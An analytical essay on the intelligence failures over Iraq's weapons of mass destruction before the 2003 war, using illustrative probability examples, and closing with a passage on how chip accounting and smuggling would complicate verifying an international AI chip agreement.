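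Analysts did not recognise what the review describes as Iraq's "clumsy but genuine" moves towards openness. They were used to a pattern they called "cheat and retreat", in which Iraq conceded only when it had to, and they took the new disclosures as further proof of how much it could hide. According to a passage in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), analysts "did not spend adequate time examining the premise" that Iraq had changed and that its statements by the end of 1995 were mostly accurate.

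The documents that Iraq handed over that August show how this could happen. Their contents gave analysts good reason to think Iraq capable of hiding more. But a government is more likely to hand over an archive of its secrets if it is giving up concealment than if it means to continue, and analysts gave too little thought to that possibility. Iraq's lies about where the boxes came from gave them some excuse, but the CIA criticizes them only for not testing the idea that Iraq had changed, which seems fair.

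According to the National Security Archive's account, the CIA faulted its analysts for not looking at events through an "Iraqi prism", from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship". An analyst in the invented example would arrive at 0.8 instead of 0.3 by asking how a government that had no weapons, but feared coups, bombing and its own scientists, would act when inspectors arrived.

The CIA also acknowledged as a more general weakness that once analysts know a party is an effective deceiver, that knowledge heavily affects how they interpret everything they see later. Some of this is sensible. A practised liar will deny having weapons whether or not he has them, so his denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and an analyst can ignore it and leave the odds unchanged. But an analyst who becomes more suspicious on hearing a denial goes further than distrust can justify, unless she has some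 reason to think an innocent Iraq would have kept quiet.

The CIA's review relies heavily on Iraq's record of deception to explain the agency's mistakes, but any agency has an interest in blaming them on a skilful opponent. The review is more convincing where the CIA criticises its own analysts for not examining an alternative, because that explanation makes the agency look worse.

### From hypothesis to presumption

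The WMD Commission was harsher. In its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), it said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons and had failed to make clear how much they were assuming. It called their initial suspicion of Iraq "not unreasonable", but said this hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to demand evidence that Iraq did not have weapons, and some treated information that contradicted their view as a sign that Iraq was still concealing its programmes.

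The aluminium tubes are the commission's main example. Most agencies believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. They reasoned that the tubes could be used in centrifuges and that Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear work. But the tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in a conventional rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

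Analysts asked whether the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge, which addresses only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. They also needed to ask how likely Iraq was to buy such tubes if it wanted rockets. The tubes' dimensions exactly matched a known rocket's, which was to be expected if Iraq wanted rockets and would be a considerable coincidence otherwise. Iraq might have chosen the dimensions as a disguise, but if analysts accept that explanation without separate evidence, no match with a rocket could count in Iraq's favour. The commission wrote that analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". The ISG later concluded that Iraq's production of 81-millimetre rockets best explained the purchases, and found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for centrifuges.

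The same presumption affected how analysts judged their sources. Nearly everything the agencies had on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The commission blamed the Defense Department's collectors for failing to vet him. It also found that CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because they matched what the analysts already believed. The reasoning was circular, because the analysts then treated his reports as further evidence that Iraq had the weapons.

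Repetition made the problem worse. The commission found that the short articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing gave an impression of mounting evidence even when they all came from the same source. In the invented example, one report with a likelihood ratio of 3 takes an analyst from 80% to 92%. If three articles repeat that report, the second and third add no information, but an analyst who counts each as new evidence multiplies her original odds of 4 to 1 by 3 three times and reaches 108 to 1, or 99%.

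Agreement between countries had a similar weakness. Other major intelligence services also thought that Iraq had banned weapons. This seemed reassuring, but services that exchange reports and share assumptions do not reach their conclusions independently. President Jacques Chirac of France was one of the few doubters. Hans Blix recalled that Chirac thought intelligence services "intoxicate each other", a recollection that the political scientist Robert Jervis repeats in a note to *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006).

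Analysts also needed to test their theory against an alternative, and the obvious one was that the inspections had worked. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, a study of the nuclear inspections, argues that US intelligence never considered this. Instead, US intelligence concentrated on the small part of the nuclear programme that remained unknown and overlooked how much the inspectors had dismantled. The study attributes this to politics, but the WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgements.

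The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) suggests analysts may also have assumed that anything without "absolute proof of destruction remained and remained active". They would then have included the quantities UNSCOM could not account for in their estimate of Iraq's working arsenal. Carnegie offered this only as a possibility because it did not have access to the full classified record.

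### The 11 suspected depots

Overhead images showed Iraq moving ammunition in 2002. Several prewar studies concluded that it had probably sent chemical munitions from its depots to supply points around the country, ready for use. The ISG later reviewed 11 sites where analysts had noted suspicious activity. The main signs were special guards, cargo trucks, vehicles that looked like decontamination trucks, and scraped topsoil near bunkers.

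Analysts considered the signs strongest at Al Musayyib, where two of the 11 sites were located, a barracks and an ammunition depot. A tanker of the type they associated with decontamination was there from late 2001 until August 2002. Trucks moved munitions in mid-2002 while the tanker was there, and workers graded the ground in July. The site also had a separately guarded area and, near the entrance, what looked like trenches for washing vehicles. One could easily read these details as evidence that Iraq had guarded chemical shells, loaded them, washed the trucks and removed the contaminated soil.

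ISG investigators visited Musayyib several times, questioned former military employees and reviewed many documents. They found plausible innocent explanations for the activity at the depots they reviewed, and did not confirm a chemical stockpile.

Each of these signs could have appeared without chemical weapons. Any army guards its ammunition, and one that expects to be bombed has good reason to move it. Tankers carry water and fuel, and people level ground for many purposes. One sign at the Miqdadiyah depot was a separately secured area. The MEK, an armed Iranian exile group, controlled it and might well have wanted to keep others out of its stores whatever they contained.

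The table summarises the signs and the follow-up recorded by the Iraq Survey Group.

| Site | Signs before the war | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Musayyib (two sites) | Suspect tanker, munitions transfers, guarded area, graded ground, possible washing trenches | Several visits, interviews and a document review |
| Miqdadiyah | Guarded area; munitions transfers with suspect tanker in 1994 and January 2003 | The ISG recovered two such tankers from the area and found no signs of decontamination work |
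| Taji, near Baghdad | Munitions transfers, tanker and security tents in 2002 | Several visits; investigators found 81-millimetre rockets and the disputed kind of aluminium tube |
| Najaf | Tighter security after Kamel defected; suspect tanker in 1996; munitions transfers in 1998 | Several visits; contractors found an unusual fuel-air bomb |
| Six others | Mostly munitions transfers in 2002 and early 2003; chemical storage at some sites before or during 1991 | No ISG investigation on the ground; looters had emptied several sites, and US forces cleared or destroyed others |

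The two tankers were the most direct physical test, because analysts had reported similar vehicles at Musayyib and three other depots. A clean tanker from Miqdadiyah is evidence against treating this type of vehicle as a reliable sign of chemical weapons, though it cannot prove what another tanker was used for at Musayyib. At Taji, a search for chemical munitions instead found the rockets that Iraq had said its tubes were for.

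The ISG's explanations are much less certain for the six sites it did not investigate on the ground. It also had trouble finding the officers who had worked at the depots, and it estimated that its experts had reviewed only about a tenth of Iraq's munitions.

Whether searching a tenth of the storage places is enough depends on how widely the weapons were spread. Suppose investigators check one place in ten, chosen at random, and would recognise any chemical round they saw. If Iraq had hidden all its chemical rounds in one place, the investigators would have a 90% chance of missing them. If it had spread the rounds across 50 places, the chance of missing them all would be about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. The ISG did not choose its sites at random and might have failed to recognise some rounds, so the real chance of a miss was higher. Even so, its search was poor evidence against a single secret cache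 but much better evidence against the pre-war theory, in which Iraq had distributed the weapons widely.

Analysts could have tested these signs before the war by checking how often the same guards, tankers and scraped ground appeared at depots that held only ordinary ammunition. They did look for similar munitions transfers elsewhere in Iraq, but finding more depots with the same signs could mean either that chemical weapons were widespread or that the signs were common at ordinary depots.

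They also had to avoid treating the signs at one depot as independent. Suppose that each of five signs is one and a half times as likely at a chemical depot as at an ordinary one. Multiplying the five ratios gives about 7.6, which would raise an 80% belief that the depot is chemical to 97%. But when an army moves ammunition, the trucks, guards and tankers tend to arrive together. If one transfer produced all five signs, the combined ratio is only 1.5 and the belief rises to 86%.

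Analysts made a comparable mistake about the defence of Baghdad. Before the war, they had reports of a "red line" around the city, beyond which Iraqi forces would use chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group's *Chemical Warfare and the Defense of Baghdad*, which draws on interviews with officials and officers, concludes that the red line was real but was a simple conventional defence in several rings, which quickly collapsed.

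An Iraqi order to comply could sound like an order to conceal. In late 2002, an order from Saddam set off a search for old weapons. American intelligence intercepted soldiers talking about the search, and US officials presented the conversation as suspicious, according to The Intercept's *Twelve Years Later, U.S. Media Still Can't Get Iraqi WMD Story Right* (2015). Soldiers clearing out forgotten shells might use almost the same words as soldiers hiding a secret stock, so the conversation alone could not show which the Americans had overheard.

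### Where reasonable suspicion ended

Jervis (2010), who led a small team that studied the failure, partly defended the analysts in *Why Intelligence Fails*. He argued that better work would have led them to be less certain "rather than to reach fundamentally different conclusions". He thought that at several points their inferences explained the available information better than the alternatives that turned out to be true. He also objected to inferring a bad method from a wrong answer, because a careful analyst can still be wrong.

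The invented example supports him. The second analyst took account of Iraq's other reasons to obstruct and gave proper weight to the searches that found nothing, yet he still thought hidden stocks were more likely than not. If he had started at 50%, the same evidence would have lowered his estimate to 36%. Whether his conclusion was reasonable therefore depends heavily on whether a high starting estimate was justified.

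Analysts had good reasons to distrust Iraq. In November 1990, US intelligence had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and after the war it discovered that Iraq had been far closer than almost anyone expected. Iraq's long denial of its biological programme added to the distrust. The ISG noted in *Regime Strategic Intent* that the UN also became warier of Iraq's admissions when it could not verify Iraq's account of its hidden missiles. The WMD Commission accepted that even a spy among Saddam's closest advisers would not have removed all doubt.

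Jervis noted in his 2006 article that Israel's intelligence service even had a team argue against the prevailing view, but the team's arguments failed to persuade. Suspicion was therefore reasonable and a sound basis for demanding inspections.

But Jervis's defence does not excuse the way analysts handled the evidence. He wrote in the same article that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's beliefs, was "rampant". Analysts had not tested other hypotheses and had ignored negative evidence. In his book he criticised intelligence agencies more generally for relying on beliefs that nothing could falsify and for failing to ask what evidence they should see if they were right. An analyst who avoided these mistakes might still have suspected Iraq in 2002, but would have had less reason to be confident.

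American analysts had been more open about their uncertainty in October 1997. They estimated then that Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a nuclear bomb, but said they had no firm evidence that it had restarted its programme and could not tell whether those years had already begun. In their 2002 estimate, they stated only "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding the programme and could have a weapon by the end of the decade. But they described the tubes as "compelling evidence", and the WMD Commission found that the estimate did not convey how thin the evidence was for its most important judgements.

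Suspicion stopped being reasonable when analysts could no longer say what would reduce it. If an analyst takes blocked gates, open gates, denials, admissions and empty bunkers all as signs of hidden weapons, none of them supports her conclusion, which rests entirely on her starting assumption. She may still hold that assumption, but she should tell her readers that it is an assumption.

This matters even for a cautious government. It could decide that a 30% chance of hidden weapons was too dangerous to accept, because missing a real arsenal might lead to many deaths. Weighing those consequences is the job of political leaders. If analysts report 90% because they fear what would happen if they were wrong, they have done part of that weighing themselves, and the leaders cannot tell.

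Leaders may not want to hear about doubts. In The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Jervis argued that presidents want clear answers, partly to sell their policies and partly because they need to sleep at night. After the October estimate, serious doubts about Curveball emerged inside the intelligence agencies. The WMD Commission found that nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about them while he was trying to remove questionable claims from his speech to the Security Council.

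## How unanswered questions became a case for war

On 26 August 2002, more than a month before the US intelligence agencies completed their joint estimate, Vice President Dick Cheney told a veterans' convention that "there is no doubt that Saddam Hussein now has weapons of mass destruction". The White House transcript, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention* (2002), also records his promise to keep searching for thousands of American servicemen who "remain unaccounted for", meaning that nobody knew what had happened to them. US officials used the same phrase about Iraq's weapons but treated it as meaning that Iraq still had them.

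Cheney sounded more certain than his evidence justified. He said that Iraq had resumed its efforts to get nuclear weapons, and cited Saddam's son-in-law among his sources. The son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, had told inspectors that Iraq's chemical and biological weapons were gone. He died in February 1996, so anything he knew about the nuclear programme was more than six years old when Cheney spoke.

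### From "unaccounted for" to "has"

In a speech in Cincinnati on 7 October 2002, President Bush went from an estimate of past production to a claim about a stockpile in two sentences. He said that Iraq had admitted to producing more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other agents, and that inspectors thought it had probably produced two to four times as much (Bush 2002, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). In the next sentence he called this "a massive stockpile of biological weapons that has never been accounted for". A day later, the White House stated in its *Global Message* (2002) that Iraq "has a massive stockpile of chemical and biological weapons never accounted for".

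The production estimate implies a stockpile only if Iraq made the extra agent, Iraq did not destroy it, and it was still potent after more than a decade. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition is 70% likely if the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Bush gave his audience only the conclusion and stated it as fact.

Secretary of State Colin Powell gave the fullest version of the argument to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. The table compares two of the quantities in his speech, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (Powell, 2003), with what Blix had told the Council nine days earlier. Blix's figures come from the text of his report in The Independent and from a UN press summary.

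| Item | Blix, 27 January 2003 | Powell, 5 February 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical bombs | Iraq declared that it used 19,500 in the 1980s, but an air force document recorded 13,000; the other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent | 6,500 bombs were "missing weaponry" |
| Anthrax | Iraq had little evidence for its declared production of 8,500 litres and no convincing evidence that it had destroyed the anthrax | Iraq could have produced 25,000 litres and had not verifiably accounted for a teaspoonful |

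The figure of 6,500 bombs was the difference between two Iraqi accounts of a war that had ended in 1988. Blix said inspectors had to treat the bombs as unaccounted for unless they found evidence to the contrary. Powell repeated this but added that "we have evidence these weapons existed" and lacked only Iraqi evidence of what had happened to them. In Blix's account, however, the evidence that the extra 6,500 had existed was Iraq's own declaration, in which Iraq also said it had used them.

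Powell then estimated that Iraq had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent. Even 500 tons is about half the amount in the 6,500 bombs alone. US analysts therefore cannot have believed that all the missing bombs survived with usable agent inside, but Powell gave both figures within a few minutes without explaining the difference.

Iraq itself had supplied the evidence for this discrepancy by handing over the air force document that its officials had taken from an inspector in 1998. Blix found this cooperation encouraging, but its main effect on Washington's case against Iraq was to add another thousand tons of missing agent.

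Powell also used the absence of weapons as evidence. At Taji, where he said four bunkers held chemical munitions, inspectors arrived on 22 December and found nothing. He took this to suggest that someone had warned the Iraqis. He also played intercepted talk of clearing out forbidden ammunition and called it part of a system for hiding things. Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, writes that captured Iraqi records point to a different motive, the government's fear that inspectors would mistake residue from a programme that had ended long before for evidence of an active one.

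Some listeners at the time distinguished evidence of Iraq's deception from evidence of a threat. On the day of the speech, Cirincione (2003), in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat*, wrote that Powell had concentrated on Iraq's deception, while most other countries wanted to know about the threat and had heard no new evidence that it was urgent or severe. Two weeks later, Iraq sent a long rebuttal in which its ambassador to the UN, Aldouri (2003), complained that Iraq had received seven minutes to answer a 90-minute presentation. Iraq was right that it had no stockpiles, but it had previously denied true accusations in much the same language.

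### Resolution 1441 and the December declaration

Powell's strongest argument concerned the burden of proof. He correctly reminded the Council that it had told Iraq to show that it had disarmed, and had not told inspectors to find what Iraq was hiding. But a burden of proof only determines who loses when a question remains open, not what the answer is. Powell went from saying that Iraq had not proved it had disarmed to claiming that it had the weapons.

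The UN Security Council had restated the burden three months earlier in *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002. The Council decided that Iraq was already in "material breach" of its obligations, a legal term for a violation serious enough to put the 1991 ceasefire in question. It gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply" and recalled its warnings of "serious consequences". Inspectors gained the right to enter any site immediately, including presidential palaces, and to interview anyone in private. Iraq had 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of all its weapons programmes.

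Under paragraph 4, "false statements or omissions" in Iraq's declaration "and" a failure to comply and cooperate would be a further material breach, which the Council would then assess. Cheney's lawyer asked the US Justice Department whether false statements or omissions alone would be enough.

In the Justice Department's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), dated 7 December, John Yoo concluded that false statements or omissions would put Iraq in further breach. Resolution 1441 listed them "and" a failure to cooperate, but he argued that "and" had to mean "or". Otherwise Iraq could submit an honest declaration, refuse all inspections, and still not be in further breach. He also cited a UN press release, which said that "any" false statement or omission would count.

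Yoo's argument shows that a complete refusal to cooperate had to be a breach even if the declaration was honest. It is less persuasive about a small error in a declaration by an otherwise cooperative state. A press release is also not a text the Council adopted. Yoo expressly left open what would count as a false statement or omission. His reading therefore set no minimum size for an error, and one wrong figure in thousands of pages might be enough.

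Iraq presented its declaration in Baghdad on the day of Yoo's opinion. It ran to 11,807 pages (Forden 2018, *Designing Denuclearization Regimes*). Blix called it "rich in volume, but poor in information", a phrase Powell later quoted. ElBaradei, speaking for the IAEA, said it contained nothing new on certain nuclear questions open since 1998.

A government with hidden weapons could have satisfied the Council by declaring them, but Iraq had almost none to declare. It could repeat its earlier account, which inspectors had already found inadequate, or look for more evidence of the 1991 destruction, though it had destroyed most of that evidence itself. It mostly repeated the earlier account, so the gaps UNSCOM had left in 1999 remained, and the United States called them omissions.

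Hidden bombs can be an "omission" from a declaration only if they exist. A reader who is already sure that they exist will see an omission in even a truthful declaration, and if he then counts that omission as evidence of the bombs, he has assumed what he set out to prove. Yet the United States and Britain stated as fact, in a draft resolution printed by CBS News, that the declaration contained "false statements and omissions".

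The draft was right on a strict reading, though partly for reasons that nobody outside Iraq could confirm. Iraq was still lying about its bulk biological agent, and its officials had cut historical details from the declaration. But the United States used these falsehoods about the past to support a claim about the present.

Powell told the Council that the declaration requirement was "an early test" of whether Iraq would cooperate, and that Iraq had failed. He later said in *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council* (Powell, 2003) that he had heard nothing to suggest that Iraq had filled the gaps. Such a test can distinguish an armed state from a disarmed one only if the disarmed state is likely to pass. Iraq could have passed more of the test by being honest about its biological agent, but it would still have failed the part that required new proof.

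### What the inspectors told the Council

UNMOVIC and the IAEA resumed inspections on 27 November 2002 and gave the Council their first full update on 27 January 2003. According to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003), Blix said Iraq had let inspectors into every site they wanted to see, with only one delay. But he said it was "not enough to open doors", because Iraq was not doing enough to answer the remaining questions. His inspectors also had information that conflicted with Iraq's claim that it had never put the nerve agent VX into weapons. That claim was false, since Iraq had used VX bombs in 1988.

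On 14 February, nine days after Powell's speech, Blix was more explicit about the limits of the evidence. He said UNMOVIC had found no banned weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions, according to the UN transcript. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he said of the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, though he added that inspectors could not exclude the possibility.

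The clearest violation that UNMOVIC established concerned missiles. According to *Report by Hans Blix*, Iraq had tested two types, the Al Samoud II and the Al Fatah, beyond the permitted range. Iraq itself had declared both missiles to the inspectors, along with an engine test stand, rebuilt equipment for casting rocket motors, and imports of rocket engines.

ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He did not claim that they had finished their work.

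The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, while Iraq was still destroying its Al Samoud II missiles on UNMOVIC's orders. The next day, Blix presented the Security Council with a draft programme for UNMOVIC's future work, as he recalled a month later in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (Blix, 2003). He had no inspectors left in Iraq to carry it out, the Council took no decision on it, and the war began that day.

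### Whether the inspectors had already succeeded

Neither UNMOVIC nor the IAEA had certified Iraq as disarmed by March 2003. Blix was still asking Iraq for evidence about anthrax, VX and thousands of munitions, and he had refused to say whether the missing weapons existed. When the ISG later found no stockpiles, many people concluded that the inspectors had been right and Washington wrong, which credited the inspectors with a finding they had never made.

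The inspectors accurately reported that they had not found weapons and could not account for old ones. But the ISG's later discovery does not show that UN inspections could have established the absence of weapons. Blix's February statements could have been identical if Iraq had kept a few hundred mustard shells in a single cache.

The inspectors also worked under unusual conditions, because Iraq was cooperating while American troops gathered in the region. Their good access that winter is weak evidence of what they could have achieved without troops nearby, or of how long Iraq would have kept cooperating after the troops left.

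Even so, hundreds of inspections had found little by March 2003. That should have made Washington less confident that Iraq had banned weapons, though it could not prove that Iraq had none.

Forden argues that inspections can never answer every question. He compares Iraq with South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear weapons voluntarily and then cooperated with the IAEA. Fully verifying South Africa's uranium balance still took 18 years. In both countries the IAEA settled for what Forden calls a "technically coherent picture", meaning an account that fits the evidence and that inspectors have tried and failed to contradict. Someone then has to decide that the picture is good enough, which he describes as a political judgement as well as a technical one. The world accepted the picture of South Africa long before the numbers were complete, but the Bush administration was not willing to make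 the same judgement about Iraq.

### Two explanations of the war

Historians disagree about why it was unwilling. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) sorts their explanations into a security school and a hegemony school.

Writers in the security school, led by the historian Melvyn Leffler, argue that the administration mainly wanted to protect the country. The attacks of 11 September 2001 left its leaders frightened and determined not to miss another threat. They worried that Iraq would give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. In their view, the gap in Iraq's records was a real cause of the war, because after the attacks American leaders would no longer accept a long-standing uncertainty.

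Scholars in the hegemony school argue that the administration mainly wanted to preserve or extend American dominance. Ahsan Butt argues that the United States needed to show its strength after the attacks, and that Iraq was a convenient target because it was weak and isolated. Others in this school think the aim was to spread democracy in the Middle East. All of them treat the weapons as more a pretext than a motive, so on their account the gap mattered because it helped the administration win support for the war.

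The security school has trouble explaining why the United States attacked Iraq rather than North Korea, which had a more advanced nuclear programme, or Iran, which gave more support to terrorists. The hegemony school has trouble explaining why the war did not come in 1998, when inspectors left Iraq and the United States was already dominant. Stieb suggests that the hegemony school might explain why the target was Iraq and the security school might explain the timing, though he doubts that the two can be fully reconciled.

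The two schools also use evidence differently. The security school relies heavily on memoirs and interviews, in which former officials have a strong incentive to say they acted out of honest fear. The hegemony school is more suspicious of these accounts, but it has to infer hidden motives from old policy papers and from how little officials debated the decision.

Some people who had worked with the intelligence believed that the decision to go to war did not depend on it. George Tenet, the CIA director, wrote in his memoir that he doubted weapons of mass destruction were the principal cause of the war, although they were "the public face put on it". Paul Pillar, a senior CIA analyst, called them "at most a subsidiary motivator". Both men had a reputation to protect, since the CIA looks less to blame if its intelligence did not drive the decision. But Cheney's August speech supports them.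 Three months before the inspectors began work, he said that their return would provide "no assurance whatsoever" and might bring "false comfort".

Scholars disagree about when Bush decided to go to war. Leffler thinks Bush remained undecided until January 2003 and sent inspectors back in a genuine attempt to disarm Iraq without war, in which case a better Iraqi account might have changed the outcome. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist, thinks the administration had committed itself to removing Saddam by the end of 2001. Stieb leans towards Mazarr's view and argues that the administration set such a high standard for the inspections that they were almost certain to fail. If Stieb is right, Iraq's missing records gave the administration a reason to declare failure, but it would probably have found another.

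### Attack without clear evidence

The political scientists Debs and Monteiro offer a version of the security argument in which a government can start a war without believing that its enemy is armed. They study preventive war, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. If a government could see everything its rival did, they argue, there would be no such wars. The rival would know that any attempt to build a bomb would bring an attack before the bomb was ready, so it would not try. War becomes possible when the government might miss the attempt, because the rival then cannot credibly promise not to build a bomb.

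A simplified version of their reasoning shows how little evidence this can require. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is secretly arming, *L* the loss if it succeeds, and *C* the cost of a war that would prevent it. A government that only compares expected losses will attack when

***p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L***

The figures below are invented.

| Case | Cost of war (*C*) | Loss if the rival arms (*L*) | Attack if *p* is above |
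|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before September 2001 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Iraq after September 2001 | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| North Korea | 200 | 250 | 80% |

Iraq is the same in the first two rows, but American leaders fear an Iraqi bomb ten times as much in the second, so a 30% suspicion that was tolerable becomes a reason for war. North Korea is safe from attack at the same level of suspicion because it could do enormous damage in response with conventional weapons.

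A disarmed state would find it very hard to reassure anyone if the chance of hidden weapons had to be below 5%. In the previous section's invented example, an analyst who started at 50% and weighed the evidence properly still put that chance at 36%. If each further search halved the odds, he would need four more independent searches to get below 5%. Missing records would make that harder, because inspectors would not know where else to look.

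Debs and Monteiro do not claim that the war was wise. They also concede that their theory cannot explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would be so damaging, and the result of the example depends heavily on that estimate. It depends as much on the cost of war. If *C* had been 200 instead of 20, the threshold in the second row would have been 50%. David Lake, whose article they are answering, argues that Washington did not try hard enough to find out what the war would cost.

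They also write that Saddam refused to acknowledge that his nuclear programme was gone, but as Helfont points out, Iraq had told the world for a decade that it had no banned weapons. Their theory depends on fear of a nuclear Iraq, but the nuclear accounts had the smallest gaps, and by the late 1990s the IAEA had a coherent picture of that programme. The large unexplained quantities were of chemical munitions and anthrax, which could kill many people but would not have protected Saddam from invasion as a nuclear bomb might have. To infer a nuclear threat from these gaps, officials had to argue from Saddam's character that a man who hid anthrax would also hide centrifuges.

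### How much the gap explains

The gap gave the US government UN figures that Iraq could not refute. Powell could cite Blix, who could dispute Powell's conclusion but not the numbers. The gap also helped bring all fifteen members of the Security Council behind Resolution 1441, including governments that opposed the war, because they agreed that Iraq had not answered the questions.

But those governments knew about the same missing bombs and anthrax as Washington did, and most of them wanted the inspections to continue. Their disagreement with the United States must therefore have come from something else, such as how dangerous they thought it was to wait or what they expected a war to achieve. The missing weapons also don't explain when the war began. UNSCOM published most of its unresolved quantities in January 1999, and for more than two and a half years no American president proposed invading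 Iraq because of them. The September 2001 attacks changed that, although Iraq had no part in them.

It is harder to say whether Bush would still have gone to war if Iraq had destroyed its weapons in front of inspectors in 1991. UN records would have shown that the old arsenal was gone. The administration could still have pointed to Saddam's intentions, his illegal missiles and his brutality, but it would have had a much weaker case, because it would have been asking Congress and the British government to go to war over what he might do in future.

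## Where an honest state's chip accounts would show gaps

Iraq could not account for thousands of old munitions, and other governments assumed it still had them. A state that joined a chip agreement would have to draw up a similar account of its AI chips. As of late November 2026, no such agreement existed, and the United States and China had not publicly committed to negotiating one.

In late September the United States and China set up what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a notification system at most, not comprehensive rules for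 AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how this would work in practice. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*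 reported no major breakthrough.

The United States and China were moving further apart on chips. The United States restricts which AI chips its companies may sell to China, and that month it tightened the restrictions, including those on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. China threatened countermeasures. China never accepted these export controls, so they are not a chip agreement. But they have driven part of the chip trade underground, and any future agreement would have to start from the records that this trade left behind.

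### Why proposals count chips

Researchers and lawyers have written the detailed proposals. For example, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Most such schemes depend at some point on knowing where the chips are. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. Unlike computer programs, which anyone can copy, chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

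Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide verification into two parts. Inspectors would first check that a state is using its declared chips as it says. They would then check that it has no undeclared uses, which means accounting for all the work done in known data centres and making sure nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

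Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. The other three sources are available now and could expose undeclared chips as well as misuse of declared ones, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Interviews were the Iraq Survey Group's most important source, but the group could question detainees.

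In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose establishing where every AI chip is on a starting date, either from the state's own declaration and physical inspections or by monitoring the factories. Cameras in the data centres or location features in the chips would then show whether any had left. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to watch. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, especially as developers learn to train one model across several sites.

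Even if an agreement counted chips only from a starting date, inspectors would need to know whether the first declaration was complete. Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, left out more than half of its chemical weapons. The obvious check is to compare the declared chips with everything the state ever acquired, which is the material balance method UNSCOM used for Iraq's munitions. Even a compliant state would probably have trouble with several terms in that balance.

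### Production and imports

The best public estimates of production come from company accounts. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which uses data from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that sales of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines the unit as a chip's peak speed divided by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

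H100-equivalents are useful for comparing countries' computing power, but an inspector cannot count them directly. If an older chip runs at a third of the H100's speed, 3,000 of them appear as 1,000 in a record of H100-equivalents and as 3,000 in a record of physical chips. Similarly, a customs officer may count the servers in a delivery while the company that bought them counts the chips inside, so both could honestly report very different totals.

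Two countries' records of the same trade can differ by billions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If we assume for illustration that each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would amount to 80,000 chips. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with smuggling, but customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as when one country records where a shipment was made and the other records where it last stopped.

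Smuggling is probably the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of US export controls. The low figure is close to the amount documented by indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI puts that amount at about a quarter of the computing power China bought legally or made itself, which implies that China acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in those two ways. Smuggled chips could therefore supply from a fifth to more than half of China's computing power.

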